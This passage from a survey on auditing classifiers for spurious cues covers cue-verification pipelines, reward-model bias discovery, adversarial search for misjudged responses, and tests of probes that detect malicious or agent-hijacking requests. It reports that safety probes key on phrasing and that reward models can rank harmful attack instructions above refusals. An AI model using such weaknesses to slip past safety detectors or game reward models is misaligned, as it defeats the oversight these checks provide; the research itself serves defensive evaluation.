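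Fisher's exact test gives the probability of seeing an association at least as strong as the observed one if the cue and the label were unrelated. With 172 cues and three labels there are 516 tests, so about 26 could pass by luck at the usual 5% level. The pipeline therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tightens the threshold so that no more than about 5% of the associations that pass should be false. A cue must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass again on a held-out 30% of the examples. The ten best cues that meet all these criteria go on to the next stage.

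So far the pipeline has examined only the data. It now runs the classifier on texts that contain the cue but for which the label the cue predicts is wrong. If the classifier gives these texts that wrong label more often than it does when the cue is absent, the cue may be misleading it.

That could still be a coincidence, so GPT-4o edits texts to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. The cue's own code confirms that the cue has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without seeing the intended answer. For n accepted pairs, let xⱼ be an original text, xⱼ′ its edited version and y the label that goes with the cue. The mean change in the predicted probability is

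Δp = (1/n) × Σ [P(y given xⱼ′) − P(y given xⱼ)].

The pipeline confirms a cue if Δp is below −0.03 and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01. For the harmless act in the invented politeness example, Δp is 0.62 − 0.92 = −0.30.

However, the pipeline would never reach the editing stage in that example. It discards any cue that appears in more than 90% of the texts with a given label, because such a cue is probably part of what the label means. It would discard courtesy, which appears in all of the acceptable texts. An auditor can switch this filter off, but the screen also requires polite texts labeled "unacceptable", and there are none. The pipeline therefore misses a cue that matches the label perfectly, even though a classifier could easily learn it.

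### Results on inference data

The inference classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa, trained on pairs of sentences called a premise and a hypothesis. The hypothesis either follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Ravuru and Srivastava chose these small, old models because earlier research had established which cues each one uses, so they could check their results against those findings.

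The pipeline confirmed nine of its ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and for each model it confirmed the same cues in all three training runs. The table shows six of the ten.

| Cue | Goes with | Odds ratio | Change on removal (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | both |
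| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | both |
| "All" or similar in one sentence, "none" or similar in the other | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | neither |

The odds ratio is a poor guide here to how much a classifier relies on a cue. Sharing more than two words has one of the lower odds ratios but the largest effect. Three of the ten cues are versions of word overlap, so the "nine cues" amount to fewer than nine separate weaknesses.

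The cue in the last row has the highest odds ratio, yet it failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that correlation doesn't guarantee reliance, but this cue is weak support for that, because the models may still rely on it. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points, a larger drop than for two of the cues confirmed for BERT. It failed because only 27 edited pairs were available, which gave the test about a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

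The odds ratio of 10.01 is uncertain because the cue's published coverage and precision imply that it appeared in only about six of the 1,500 held-out examples, five of them contradictions. The three cues confirmed only for BERT are better evidence, because removing them changed RoBERTa's predictions by less than 3 points even though the correlations in the data were the same for both models.

### How far to trust the edits

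One graduate-level reviewer examined 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the correct label (45 of 50 on inference and 49 of 50 on toxicity). The inference failures were mild, such as changing "never" to "rarely".

Even mild failures can matter when the measured effects are this small. If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, a perfect classifier would lower its probability of "contradiction" on those pairs, which alone could change the mean by up to 10 points. RoBERTa's results are somewhat reassuring because the pipeline gave both models the same edits. If changed labels had caused the results for the three BERT-only cues, RoBERTa's predictions should have moved too.

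Edits also have side effects. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied these in reward models. They found that a language model asked to change only a response's sentiment might also fix its typing errors. A reward model that dislikes typing errors would then appear to respond to sentiment. Their remedy is to rewrite twice. For a response y that has the property W, the language model first removes W and then puts it back, and the estimated effect is

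R(W removed, then restored) − R(W removed),

where R is the reward. Both versions have been through the language model, so the corrected typing errors cancel out. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the reward. *UNMASK* compares the original text with a single edit, so its Δp includes whatever else GPT-4o tidied up.

Removing cues jointly is another source of error. When a text contains several cues, GPT-4o removes as many as it can together, and each cue whose code confirms its removal is assigned the whole change. For example, a comment that calls Muslims stupid contains a religious term and an insult. If removing both lowers the predicted probability of "toxic" by 60 points, each cue is assigned a 60-point change, although the insult may account for nearly all of it. As long as the cues affect the probability in the same direction, Δp is an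 upper limit on each cue's individual effect.

### Why the sentiment classifiers passed

Ravuru and Srivastava included sentiment as a case where verification should confirm no cues. They trained BERT on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. The statistical stage picked out words such as "superb" and "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five cues on SST-2 and eight on IMDB occurred often enough to test, and verification confirmed none of them. The average changes were −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 points on IMDB.

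They give two readings of this result. One is that "superb" is legitimate evidence of a good review, so a method for finding spurious cues should not flag it. The other is that the classifiers have learned to ignore these words. The second doesn't follow, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment. A favourable review that loses "superb" must still express approval in some other way. GPT-4o was told not to substitute a synonym, but it could still describe the film's merits differently, and a long IMDB review usually contains plenty of other praise. A classifier that counts words of praise could therefore give nearly the same output before and after the edit.

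Suppose the invented norm classifier responds to any polite wording, but the cue's code looks only for the word "please". If the editor replaces "please" with "if you would be so kind", the code returns false but the classifier's score doesn't change, so Δp is zero even though the classifier relies heavily on politeness.

An edit that *UNMASK* presents as a success does something similar on the inference data. In the original hypothesis, temples in Nepal may not take the pagoda form because "no one knows" the style. In the edited version, they "cannot" take it because the style is "unknown". The code for negation finds no negative words in the edited sentence because "cannot" isn't on its list, but the sentence is as negative as the original.

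There is also evidence that the IMDB classifier responds to these words. All eight IMDB cues had passed the earlier screen, which means that when a review contained the word but had the opposite label, the classifier gave it the word's associated label unusually often. Mixed reviews might explain this instead.

The null results on sentiment therefore show that the pipeline is unlikely to treat words that carry the meaning of the label as spurious cues, but they don't show that it would detect a spurious cue in a sentiment classifier. A better test would be to plant one, for example by adding a meaningless word to most of the favourable reviews before training, and check whether the pipeline confirms it.

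### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Many are also labelled by which of eight identity groups they mention. A classifier trained on this collection can learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. It will then flag harmless comments by or about that group.

The pipeline did not use the identity labels, but six of its ten cues contained identity terms. Together they covered six of the eight groups (Christian, Muslim, other religions, black, white and LGBTQ), but not male or female. When Ravuru and Srivastava took the ten single words most strongly associated with the labels, all ten were insults and none named a group.

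Removing the cues lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 percentage points, and the pipeline confirmed all ten cues for both BERT and RoBERTa. These figures overstate each cue's separate effect because the test removed cues together. In a stricter test that removed one cue and kept the others, nine of the ten still passed for BERT.

Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, at 66.8 points. But an insult is legitimate evidence that a comment is toxic, just as "superb" is legitimate evidence that a review is favourable. The pipeline shows which words the classifier responds to, but not whether it should respond to them, so an auditor still has to remove legitimate cues from the list by hand.

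The developers then used the cues to repair the classifier. They grouped the training comments by label and by whether each cue was present, and sampled the same number of comments from each group. They retrained only the network's last layer on this balanced sample, a method called deep feature reweighting. They measured the result by worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy across 16 groups (toxic and non-toxic comments for each of eight identities).

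| Source of the cues | Worst-group accuracy, BERT |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% |
| Ten most associated words | 64.8% |
| Language model's suggestions, unfiltered | 65.1% |
| Most associated words, with statistical filter | 68.2% |
| UNMASK, nine confirmed cues | 71.8% |

RoBERTa improved from 55.7% to 72.1%. Earlier work with hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%, so the automatic cues were about as useful as the human labels. Using these cues lowered BERT's average accuracy slightly, from 92.6% to 91.0%.

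Whether verification contributed to this is less clear. With all ten cues, including the one that failed the stricter test, BERT reached 70.7%. The 1.1-point difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. The repair method mattered more. The UNMASK cues gave 66.0%, below the 69.3% from the list of insults, when the classifier was trained alongside a second model that is given only the cues. The UNMASK cues made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments about every identity group and less accurate on toxic ones. Erasing the cues from the classifier's activations, a technique covered later, gave 65.4%.

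### Cues that code can't express

A line of code can count words or compare lengths, but it can't detect a condescending tone or a political topic. Lists of typical words catch only part of a style or topic. This is a serious gap for a norm classifier because courteous wording is a matter of style.

Current reward models have this problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models. It found that the known preferences for length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist, along with a bias towards the writing styles of particular language models. A short test on the text for this style bias would be hard to write.

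Ravuru and Srivastava applied their pipeline to RewardBench 2, a benchmark of better and worse responses for testing reward models. In its safety section, a refusal phrase after a request for personal information was associated with the better response (odds ratio 161). In another section, responses of more than 300 words tended to be the worse ones. Ravuru and Srivastava describe these patterns as known reward-model biases, but they ran no reward model, so they showed only correlations in the benchmark. Some of these correlations are probably legitimate, because refusing to give out personal information is often the right response.

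Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, let the language model describe cues in plain English instead. It sees a set of responses with their rewards and suggests properties that the high-scoring ones share. Other language models then rewrite responses with and without each property. A property A counts as a bias if the reward model prefers responses that have it,

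average of [R(response with A) − R(response without A)] > 0,

while a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers responses without it more than half the time. The pipeline keeps the most promising properties, asks for variations on them and repeats.

Wang and colleagues tried this on Skywork-V2-8B, then the top model on RewardBench 2, using 20 conversation topics. They found 17 candidate biases, of which 10 held up on unseen prompts with several different rewriters. When users asked for help with unethical behaviour, the reward model gave higher scores to responses that described the mistakes that get people caught. On political questions, it gave higher scores to responses with triple spaces between words. The search found this cue indirectly, after a typing error in one sampled response led to suggestions about spelling, then repeated words, then extra spaces.

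The definition of a bias depends partly on the judge's opinion, so the judge's norms affect what counts as one. For example, one of the ten biases was suggesting a mental-health professional to a conspiracy believer who finds the topic distressing, which many people would call good advice.

To find out what the pipeline misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases, such as a bonus for responses that open with "Sure". The language model could suggest the right property even when the bonus was small compared with random noise. It did best when the property was common but far from universal in the sampled responses. If a cue never appears in the samples, the pipeline can find it only later, by varying another suggestion.

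Plausible suggestions are also often wrong. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why a reward model prefers one response to another. They tested each explanation by adding the property it named to the losing response and removing it from the winning one. GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Training the explainer on the test results raised this to 48% at best. An auditor who reads such explanations without running the edits would often blame the wrong cue.

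He and colleagues also retrained three reward models on pairs in which the worse response had gained a suspected cue. Accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose by 7.6, 8.5 and 1.0 points. But retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it by 4.6, 6.0 and 0.6 points, so the discovered cues account for at most about 3 points of the improvement.

### Searching for misjudged responses

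Researchers can search for a classifier's errors without anyone first suggesting a cue. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) introduced REFORM, which uses the reward model's own scores to guide the search. They tested it on reward models trained on two datasets about harmful and harmless responses, so these models are norm classifiers.

To find a bad response with a high score, they first train a language model on preferences with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad responses. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step REFORM takes the five most likely next tokens and chooses the token t that maximises

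r(x, y + t) + α log π(t given x and y),

where x is the prompt, y is the response so far, r is the reward and π is the language model's probability. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the text readable. To find a good response with a low score, REFORM starts from a normally trained language model and steers towards low rewards.

A generated response counts as a failure if it reverses the correct order, for example if a new bad response scores higher than the original good one. For a prompt about how to obtain someone's personal data illegally, the dataset's preferred response scored 3.4, while a generated response that was full of misspellings and recommended a malicious program scored 6.0. In another case, a refusal to help with a cyberattack, written in erratic capitals, scored −1.2, while a response explaining how to carry out the attack scored 2.1.

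Pathmanathan and Huang then took the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently and generated variants of them. They added the failures to the training data with the correct ordering and retrained the model from scratch. On average it became more robust to padding, repetition and misspelling, though slightly less so to capital letters. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each test set had 512 pairs, so these drops are about three and nine pairs. Fine-tuning the existing model on the failures alone worked much worse, leaving accuracy on the second dataset at 51.5%, close to guessing.

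The method finds failures but not the reasons for them, as Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge. The refusal in capitals could have scored badly because of the capitals, the spelling or the refusal itself. To find out which, an auditor would have to go back to minimal pairs and change one of these at a time. Wang and colleagues say more generally that examples like this don't easily translate into descriptions of a bias.

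A search can find errors that nobody would think to describe. Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with random changes and with a language model that rewrote responses according to a list of attributes. Both alternatives found bad responses that scored too high, but they did poorly at finding good responses that scored too low, and REFORM did better at this. A search guided by the score also resembles what an agent does when it trains on that score, so an agent might find the same failures. However, the search covers only text that its language model is likely to write. When the researchers allowed ten or more candidate tokens per step instead of five, they found more bad responses with high scores, but the text became less readable.

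*BiasScope* (2026) combines the two approaches to study language models that judge other models' answers. It collects a judge's mistakes and the judge's explanations of them, and a second model uses these to propose named biases for an auditor to test.

*ARES* (2026) is closer to REFORM. It attacks a language model and its reward model together, turns the reward model's failures into new preference pairs, and mixes these with ordinary pairs for fine-tuning. It also checks whether the repaired system has started to refuse harmless requests. This check matters for any such repair, because a reward model trained on many harmful responses that had received high scores could learn to penalize anything that resembles them, and that resemblance would be another spurious cue.

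## Testing on data sources withheld from training

To edit texts or search for misjudged ones, an auditor has to examine individual texts and work out what is wrong with them. A cruder test that avoids this work is to run the classifier on a whole collection of texts that was not used in training and that someone else gathered in a different way. If the classifier relies on some quirk of its training collections, its accuracy should fall, even if nobody knows what the quirk is.

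Such quirks are common because developers often build a training set by merging public datasets, many of which have only one label. For example, all the messages in a collection of office emails may be labeled harmless, while a collection of dangerous requests may be labeled entirely harmful. Any feature typical of a source, such as email headers, sentence length or a stray space left by a script, then appears with the same label throughout that source.

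### How the test works

Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the items together and splits them into, say, five parts. The developer trains on four parts, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Every source contributes to both the training and the test data, so a classifier can score well just by recognising the source.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing splits the data by source instead. Given sources D₁ to D_K, the developer trains a classifier on all of them except Dᵢ, tests it on Dᵢ, and repeats this for every i. The formatting of Dᵢ can no longer help the classifier, which never saw that formatting with a label. The drop from the cross-validation result estimates how much of that result depends on having seen the source before.

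Researchers often measure the drop in AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is easiest to understand as a count of pairs. Take every pair made up of one acceptable and one unacceptable item. Then

AUC = (pairs in which the acceptable item scores higher) / (all pairs),

with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, random scores give about 0.5, and a reversed ranking gives 0. The invented politeness classifier has an AUC of 1 on its training data, where harmless acts score 2.5 and harmful ones −0.5. On a withheld source that describes harmful acts politely (1.5) and harmless acts bluntly (0.5), its AUC is 0. If all four kinds of item are equally common, it ranks three pairs out of four correctly, for an AUC of 0.75.

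AUC doesn't depend on the classification threshold or on how common each label is, which helps when these differ between sources. But AUC compares pairs of examples with different labels, so it can't be computed for a source with only one label. Researchers handle such sources by pooling the scores from all the withheld sources and computing a single AUC.

### Classifiers of malicious requests

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this test to classifiers that separate malicious from benign requests to a language model. Some of the malicious items are requests for harmful content, which makes these norm classifiers, but others are attempts to take control of an AI agent. Each classifier is a probe, here a logistic regression on a language model's internal activations.

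The data came from 18 datasets with about 105,000 items, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged the smallest dataset into a closely related one, which left 17 sources to withhold. Six were entirely malicious, five entirely benign and six mixed.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, withheld sources | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
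| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The AUCs in the last row imply a gap of 16.9, but Fomin gives 16.5.)

A conventional held-out test set would not have revealed the problem. Six of the sources come with official test sets, and the Llama classifier's AUC on these was 0.997. For one of these sources, its accuracy was 94.5% when the rest of the source was in the training data, but 69.1% when the whole source was withheld. For another, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The two figures for each source come from different samples, so small differences between them mean little.

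Results also varied widely around the average. With their source withheld from training, the Llama classifier caught 90.8% of the items in one dataset of harmful requests and 42.8% in another. In a source made up entirely of malicious items, the Llama classifier caught 98.9% and the classifier built on the smallest Qwen model caught none. All four models scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, so a developer could not have predicted this variation from those scores.

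Single-label sources explain only part of the gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five of the six mixed sources. Fomin treats the sixth as nearly single-label because it is 95% malicious. Recognising a mixed source doesn't reveal the label, so the classifier must have learned something else that holds only within a source.

Part of a gap can come from the test procedure. Withholding a malicious source of 10,000 items lowers the malicious share of the training data from 47% to about 41%, and withholding a benign source of that size raises it to about 52%. Classifiers tend to favour the more common label in training, so withholding a source shifts its scores towards the wrong label. Austin, Pe'er and Korem demonstrated this in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) by withholding single items. Logistic regression averaged an AUC of 0.23 on random data,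 where it should average 0.5. Keeping the label balance constant across training sets removed the bias. Fomin's logistic regression gives the two labels equal total weight, which should remove most of it too.

### Weights that depend on one source

To find out what the classifier had learned, Fomin trained a second version on the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a few active units out of many. For Llama, this version had a lower AUC on withheld sources (0.838), but each of its weights applies to a latent that a person can try to interpret.

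Let wⱼ be the weight of latent j when the classifier trains on every source, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when source i is withheld. The retention score is the smallest ratio between them:

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

Suppose that a latent for email headers has a weight of −4, which counts towards "benign". When the classifier is trained without the office emails, this weight shrinks to −0.4, so the latent's retention is at most 0.1. A latent for threats has a weight of 3 that never falls below 2.7, so its retention is 0.9. Fomin calls a latent a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less.

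By that rule, 14 of the 50 latents with the largest weights were shortcuts in Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 in Gemma (44%). These shares depend heavily on the threshold. For Llama, the share is 14% at a threshold of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

A simpler check would compare how often a latent is active on malicious and benign items. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts would have passed it, because they were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious items. One of the six kept only 3% of its weight when one source was left out.

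Low retention doesn't prove that a cue is spurious. If only one source contains requests for financial fraud, a latent for fraud may lose most of its weight when that source is withheld, even though fraud is a good reason to reject a request. Weight can also move between latents that carry similar information. And because the score is the worst case over all sources, one unusual source is enough to give a latent a low score.

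The malicious-request classifier had access to information about each item's source. A separate classifier trained on the same latents identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Its accuracy on the raw activations was 89.1%. The language model therefore encodes the source, but that alone doesn't show that the malicious-request classifier relies on it.

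Fomin tested whether the classifier relied on the 14 shortcut latents in Llama by ablating them. Mean AUC on the mixed sources barely changed, going from 0.867 to 0.866, though one source rose by 2.8 points and another fell by 2.4. Fomin attributes the stable mean to other latents that carry overlapping information and compensate, so the paper does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The result suggests that retention scores, which identify weights that are unstable across sources, can't simply be used as a repair list, since deleting those weights did not reduce the gap.

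### Seven remedies that did not work

Fomin also tried standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its sources, six of them on Llama and the last on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change on withheld sources (points) |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training to hide the source | +0.4 |
| Removing 16 directions that identify the source | −1.75 |
| Weighting items by 1/(size of source) | −1.0 |
| Weighting items by 1/√(size of source) | −0.5 |
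| Balancing the categories of malicious request | −0.8 |
| Balancing labels within each source | 0.0 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut latents to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of the methods Fomin tested comes close to closing a gap of 8 points or more. Fomin did not tune every method exhaustively and found no settings at which adversarial training was both helpful and stable, so better versions may exist.

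The second row shows the effect of removing the 16 directions (weighted combinations of activations) that were most useful for telling the sources apart. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the targeted ones must have carried information that helped detect malicious requests in new sources. The effect of removing them ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on one source to a loss of 34.4 on another. The classifier's weights also overlapped with these directions by 9.2%, against 0.4% expected by chance. Fomin takes this as evidence, but not proof, that information about the source and information about harm partly share the same directions. If so, a developer can't delete one without losing some of the other.

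### Toxicity, hate speech and moral language

An easier version of the test is to train a classifier on one dataset and try it on another. The comic-strip classifier described earlier did fairly well at this in 2019, but recent results for toxicity are much worse. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on Civil Comments. Its AUC was 0.940 on held-out comments from the same collection, but 0.564, little better than chance, on HateXplain, a set of social media posts.

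Differences in labelling account for some of that, so it can't all be attributed to spurious cues. Surana counted a HateXplain post as toxic only if most annotators had called it hate speech, so a post that was merely offensive counted as non-toxic. A classifier that had learned the Civil Comments labels perfectly would flag many of those posts, and these would be scored as errors. *xList-Hate* (2026) makes the general point that hate speech datasets follow different and often unstated definitions.

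In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) provide some evidence on how much the definitions matter. They trained BERT on each of three hate speech datasets and tested it on the other two. The average AUC over the six train-test pairs was 0.672. Retraining with 2,000 human-labelled examples from the new dataset raised it to 0.891, but the classifier could have improved by learning that dataset's definition of hate speech just as easily as by unlearning a spurious cue.

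LLaMA-3-8B, a general language model given a prompt but no training on the three datasets' labels, averaged 0.874 across them. If the datasets' definitions were incompatible, no single reading of "hate speech" should do so well on all three. BERT's poor transfer therefore probably reflects what it learned from each dataset as well as differences in what the labels mean. However, the datasets are older than LLaMA-3, so its original training data may have included them.

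Some performance gaps between data sources come from differences in content. *ToxSyn-PT* (2025) reports that Portuguese classifiers trained on general social media abuse miss most hatred aimed at minorities, and that a classifier trained on such hatred does poorly on general abuse. The paper attributes this to a difference in language: everyday abuse tends to be explicit and hatred of minorities more indirect. A classifier trained only on explicit abuse may have learned a legitimate cue that doesn't cover indirect hatred.

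Most work on moral language tries to identify the values a text appeals to, such as care, loyalty or authority. These models don't score acceptability, so they are not norm classifiers, but they learn from similar data. *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) trained such classifiers on Twitter or Reddit and tested them on the other platform. Those trained on Twitter found only about 1% to 2% of the appeals to authority on Reddit.

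The choice of metric can make a gap look larger or smaller. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) report results for an existing model, Mformer, on its three training corpora and five unseen ones. Its average F1, which combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of relevant texts it flags, falls from 0.65 to 0.44, while its average AUC falls only from 0.82 to 0.74. F1 depends on the threshold and on how common each value is in the new data, so some of its drop may not reflect worse ranking of texts. Base rates can differ greatly between datasets. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) examines face-analysis datasets in which one facial movement has a prevalence of 59% in one dataset and 1% in another.

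### Which sources, and which cue

The result of a withheld-source test depends on which other sources the classifier was trained on. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one malicious and one benign dataset to detect malicious requests. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out items from the same datasets, but with Llama-3.1-8B, the probes caught only 15% to 42% of the requests in a new malicious dataset. Fomin's classifier for the same language model caught 90.8% of the requests in that dataset. It had not trained on that dataset either, but it had trained on 16 other sources. The two studies differ in other ways, so the number of sources may not explain the whole difference in detection rates.

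Some of that success came from having similar datasets in the training data. When Fomin withheld both datasets of plainly harmful requests together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because training on either one had improved accuracy on the other. An audit also found that 10.5% of items in the collection, all benign, appeared in more than one dataset. A source that shares items with the training data isn't fully withheld, and Fomin expects that removing the duplicates would widen the gap.

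Conversely, two batches of data under one name can differ, and an auditor who treats them as a single source would miss the difference. Shubeli and colleagues adapted BERT classifiers from the two other datasets to HatEval, using 2,000 of its human labels along with labels from LLaMA-3. The adapted classifiers reached AUCs of 0.871 and 0.865 on held-out tweets from HatEval's training release, but 0.657 and 0.683 on its official test set. Earlier work had found that tweets with certain hashtags and terms were hateful at different rates in the two releases.

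Withholding sources one at a time won't reveal a flaw that they all share. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) trained probes to tell whether a moral question was framed in terms of rules or outcomes, which again is a different task from judging acceptability. Shi put the questions from every source into templates, with openings such as "Given the social rule that" and "Considering the outcomes". Accuracy on four withheld sources was 100%, 100%, 90% and 51.7%, and the lowest figure was for the source in which both kinds of question opened the same way. On 32 newly written questions without the templates, accuracy was 59.4% (19 correct), which is too low to rule out guessing. A norm classifier could fail in the same way if the same crowdsourcing platform, instructions or language model produced all of its training sources.

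Even a large gap doesn't show which cue is responsible. To find out, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious requests with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that a request for a weapon became a request for bread. The probes still classified most of these requests as malicious, and accuracy fell from about 99% to between 8% and 37%. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless requests from two of the datasets, accuracy on those rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. The content was harmless before and after, so the probes must have been responding to the phrasing. They also flagged 40% to 80% of a separate set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

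## Saliency scores for the words of an input

Testing a classifier on a withheld source can show that it relies on a spurious cue, but identifying the cue takes more work. Saliency scores are meant to reduce that work by scoring how much each word of an input contributed to one prediction. If "please" scores highest when a classifier accepts a description of a theft, the auditor has a cue to investigate.

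Different saliency methods can rank the same words very differently. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows the scores that four common methods gave the words of a film review for the same BERT sentiment classifier. One method gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. Someone who suspected that the classifier relied on names couldn't tell from these scores whether it did.

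### How the methods compute a score

A language model represents each token i of a text as a list of numbers xᵢ, called its embedding. Let f(x) be the classifier's output for the whole text x. The gradient ∇ᵢf(x) lists how fast the output changes as each number in xᵢ changes slightly.

The gradient norm is the length of that list when treated as a vector:

sᵢ = ‖∇ᵢf(x)‖ = √(sum of the squared entries of ∇ᵢf(x)).

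This is the L2 norm. It is never negative, so it measures how sensitive the output is to a token but not in which direction.

Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the results:

sᵢ = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ.

The invented politeness classifier computes its score as 0.5 − h + 2p, so its gradient is −1 for harm and 2 for politeness for every input. For a politely worded harmful act, both inputs are 1, so gradient times input gives −1 to harm and +2 to politeness. An auditor would immediately see that politeness outweighs harm in the score.

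Both methods use the slope at a single point, which can mislead when the output has levelled off. For a polite, harmless act, removing the politeness lowers the probability of "acceptable" from 0.92 to 0.62, a change of 0.30. But the logistic curve is nearly flat at 0.92, so gradient times input, applied to the probability, gives politeness a score of only 0.14.

Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a path. The auditor chooses a baseline b, an input that is supposed to carry no information, such as a row of mask tokens. The path runs in a straight line from b to x:

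sᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(b + α(x − b)) dα.

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at about 100 points along the path. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. With a baseline of h = 0 and p = 0, politeness in the last example gets the full 0.30. One weakness for text is that the points along the path don't correspond to texts, because there is no word halfway between two others.

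LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) uses no gradients. It masks random subsets of the words, runs the classifier on each damaged text and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. Let zᵢ be 1 if word i stays and 0 if LIME masks it, and let x_z be the resulting text. LIME finds the weights that minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(x_z) − w₀ − Σ wᵢzᵢ)²,

where the outer sum runs over the damaged texts and π(z) gives more weight to those closer to the original. The weight wᵢ is the score of word i. The invented classifier is already linear, so LIME recovers −1 and 2 exactly.

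Occlusion, also called feature ablation, is a still simpler method that removes one word at a time and records the change in the output. This amounts to generating a minimal pair for every word. Occlusion can miss redundant cues. If a text contains "please" and "thank you" and either is enough for a high score, removing only one leaves the output unchanged, so both score zero.

### Cues that the input lacks

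If the harmful act is bluntly worded, so that p = 0, gradient times input still gives −1 to harm but 2 × 0 = 0 to politeness. To an auditor, the classifier appears to respond only to harm, although adding a courteous phrase would reverse its verdict.

Integrated gradients give the same zero if the baseline has p = 0. If the baseline is a polite, harmless act, politeness gets a score of (0 − 1) × 2 = −2, which reveals the cue. But an auditor who didn't already suspect politeness would have little reason to choose that baseline. The problem is worse in real text, because a missing phrase has no position at which to display a score.

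In *XAI-Units*, a set of tests for saliency methods, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) call an input whose zero value matters a "pertinent negative". Their example is a heart rate of zero, which is very informative about a patient. Their test doesn't quite capture the problem, because it computes the correct scores by setting features to zero, which gives a feature that is already zero a correct score of zero.

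Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, give more direct evidence. SHAP, another complete method, averages a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features. Xie and Al-Moubayed applied SHAP and the gradient methods to a sentiment classifier built from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, and scored the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead of words. When they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, the scores identified the changed latents with an AUC of 0.79. The AUC was only 0.52, close to chance, when they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word.

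### Planting a cue and looking for it

On ordinary data nobody knows which words a classifier uses, so saliency scores can't be checked against a correct answer. Bastings and colleagues made this check possible by planting cues in three datasets. Two contain film reviews, and the third contains Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, so a classifier trained on it is a norm classifier.

They used artificial tokens that didn't occur in the original data, in three arrangements:

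- Single token: one of two tokens appears, and which one it is fixes the label.
- Token in context: the same token fixes the label, but only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens appear, and whichever comes first fixes the label.

The last two imitate real cues such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where no single word indicates the label. The researchers copied random examples, inserted the tokens and set the label to match, which made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token cues, they also inserted single special tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that one token alone would carry no information about the label.

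They then trained pairs of models of the same type, one on the mixed data and one on the original data. On a test set in which every text contained the cue, the models trained on mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate, while those trained on the original data were 50% accurate. The surrounding text therefore didn't help predict these labels, and the models trained on mixed data must have used the cue. Accuracy on the original test sets barely changed.

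Finally, they ranked the tokens of each text by each method. If the cue has k tokens, the precision for one text is

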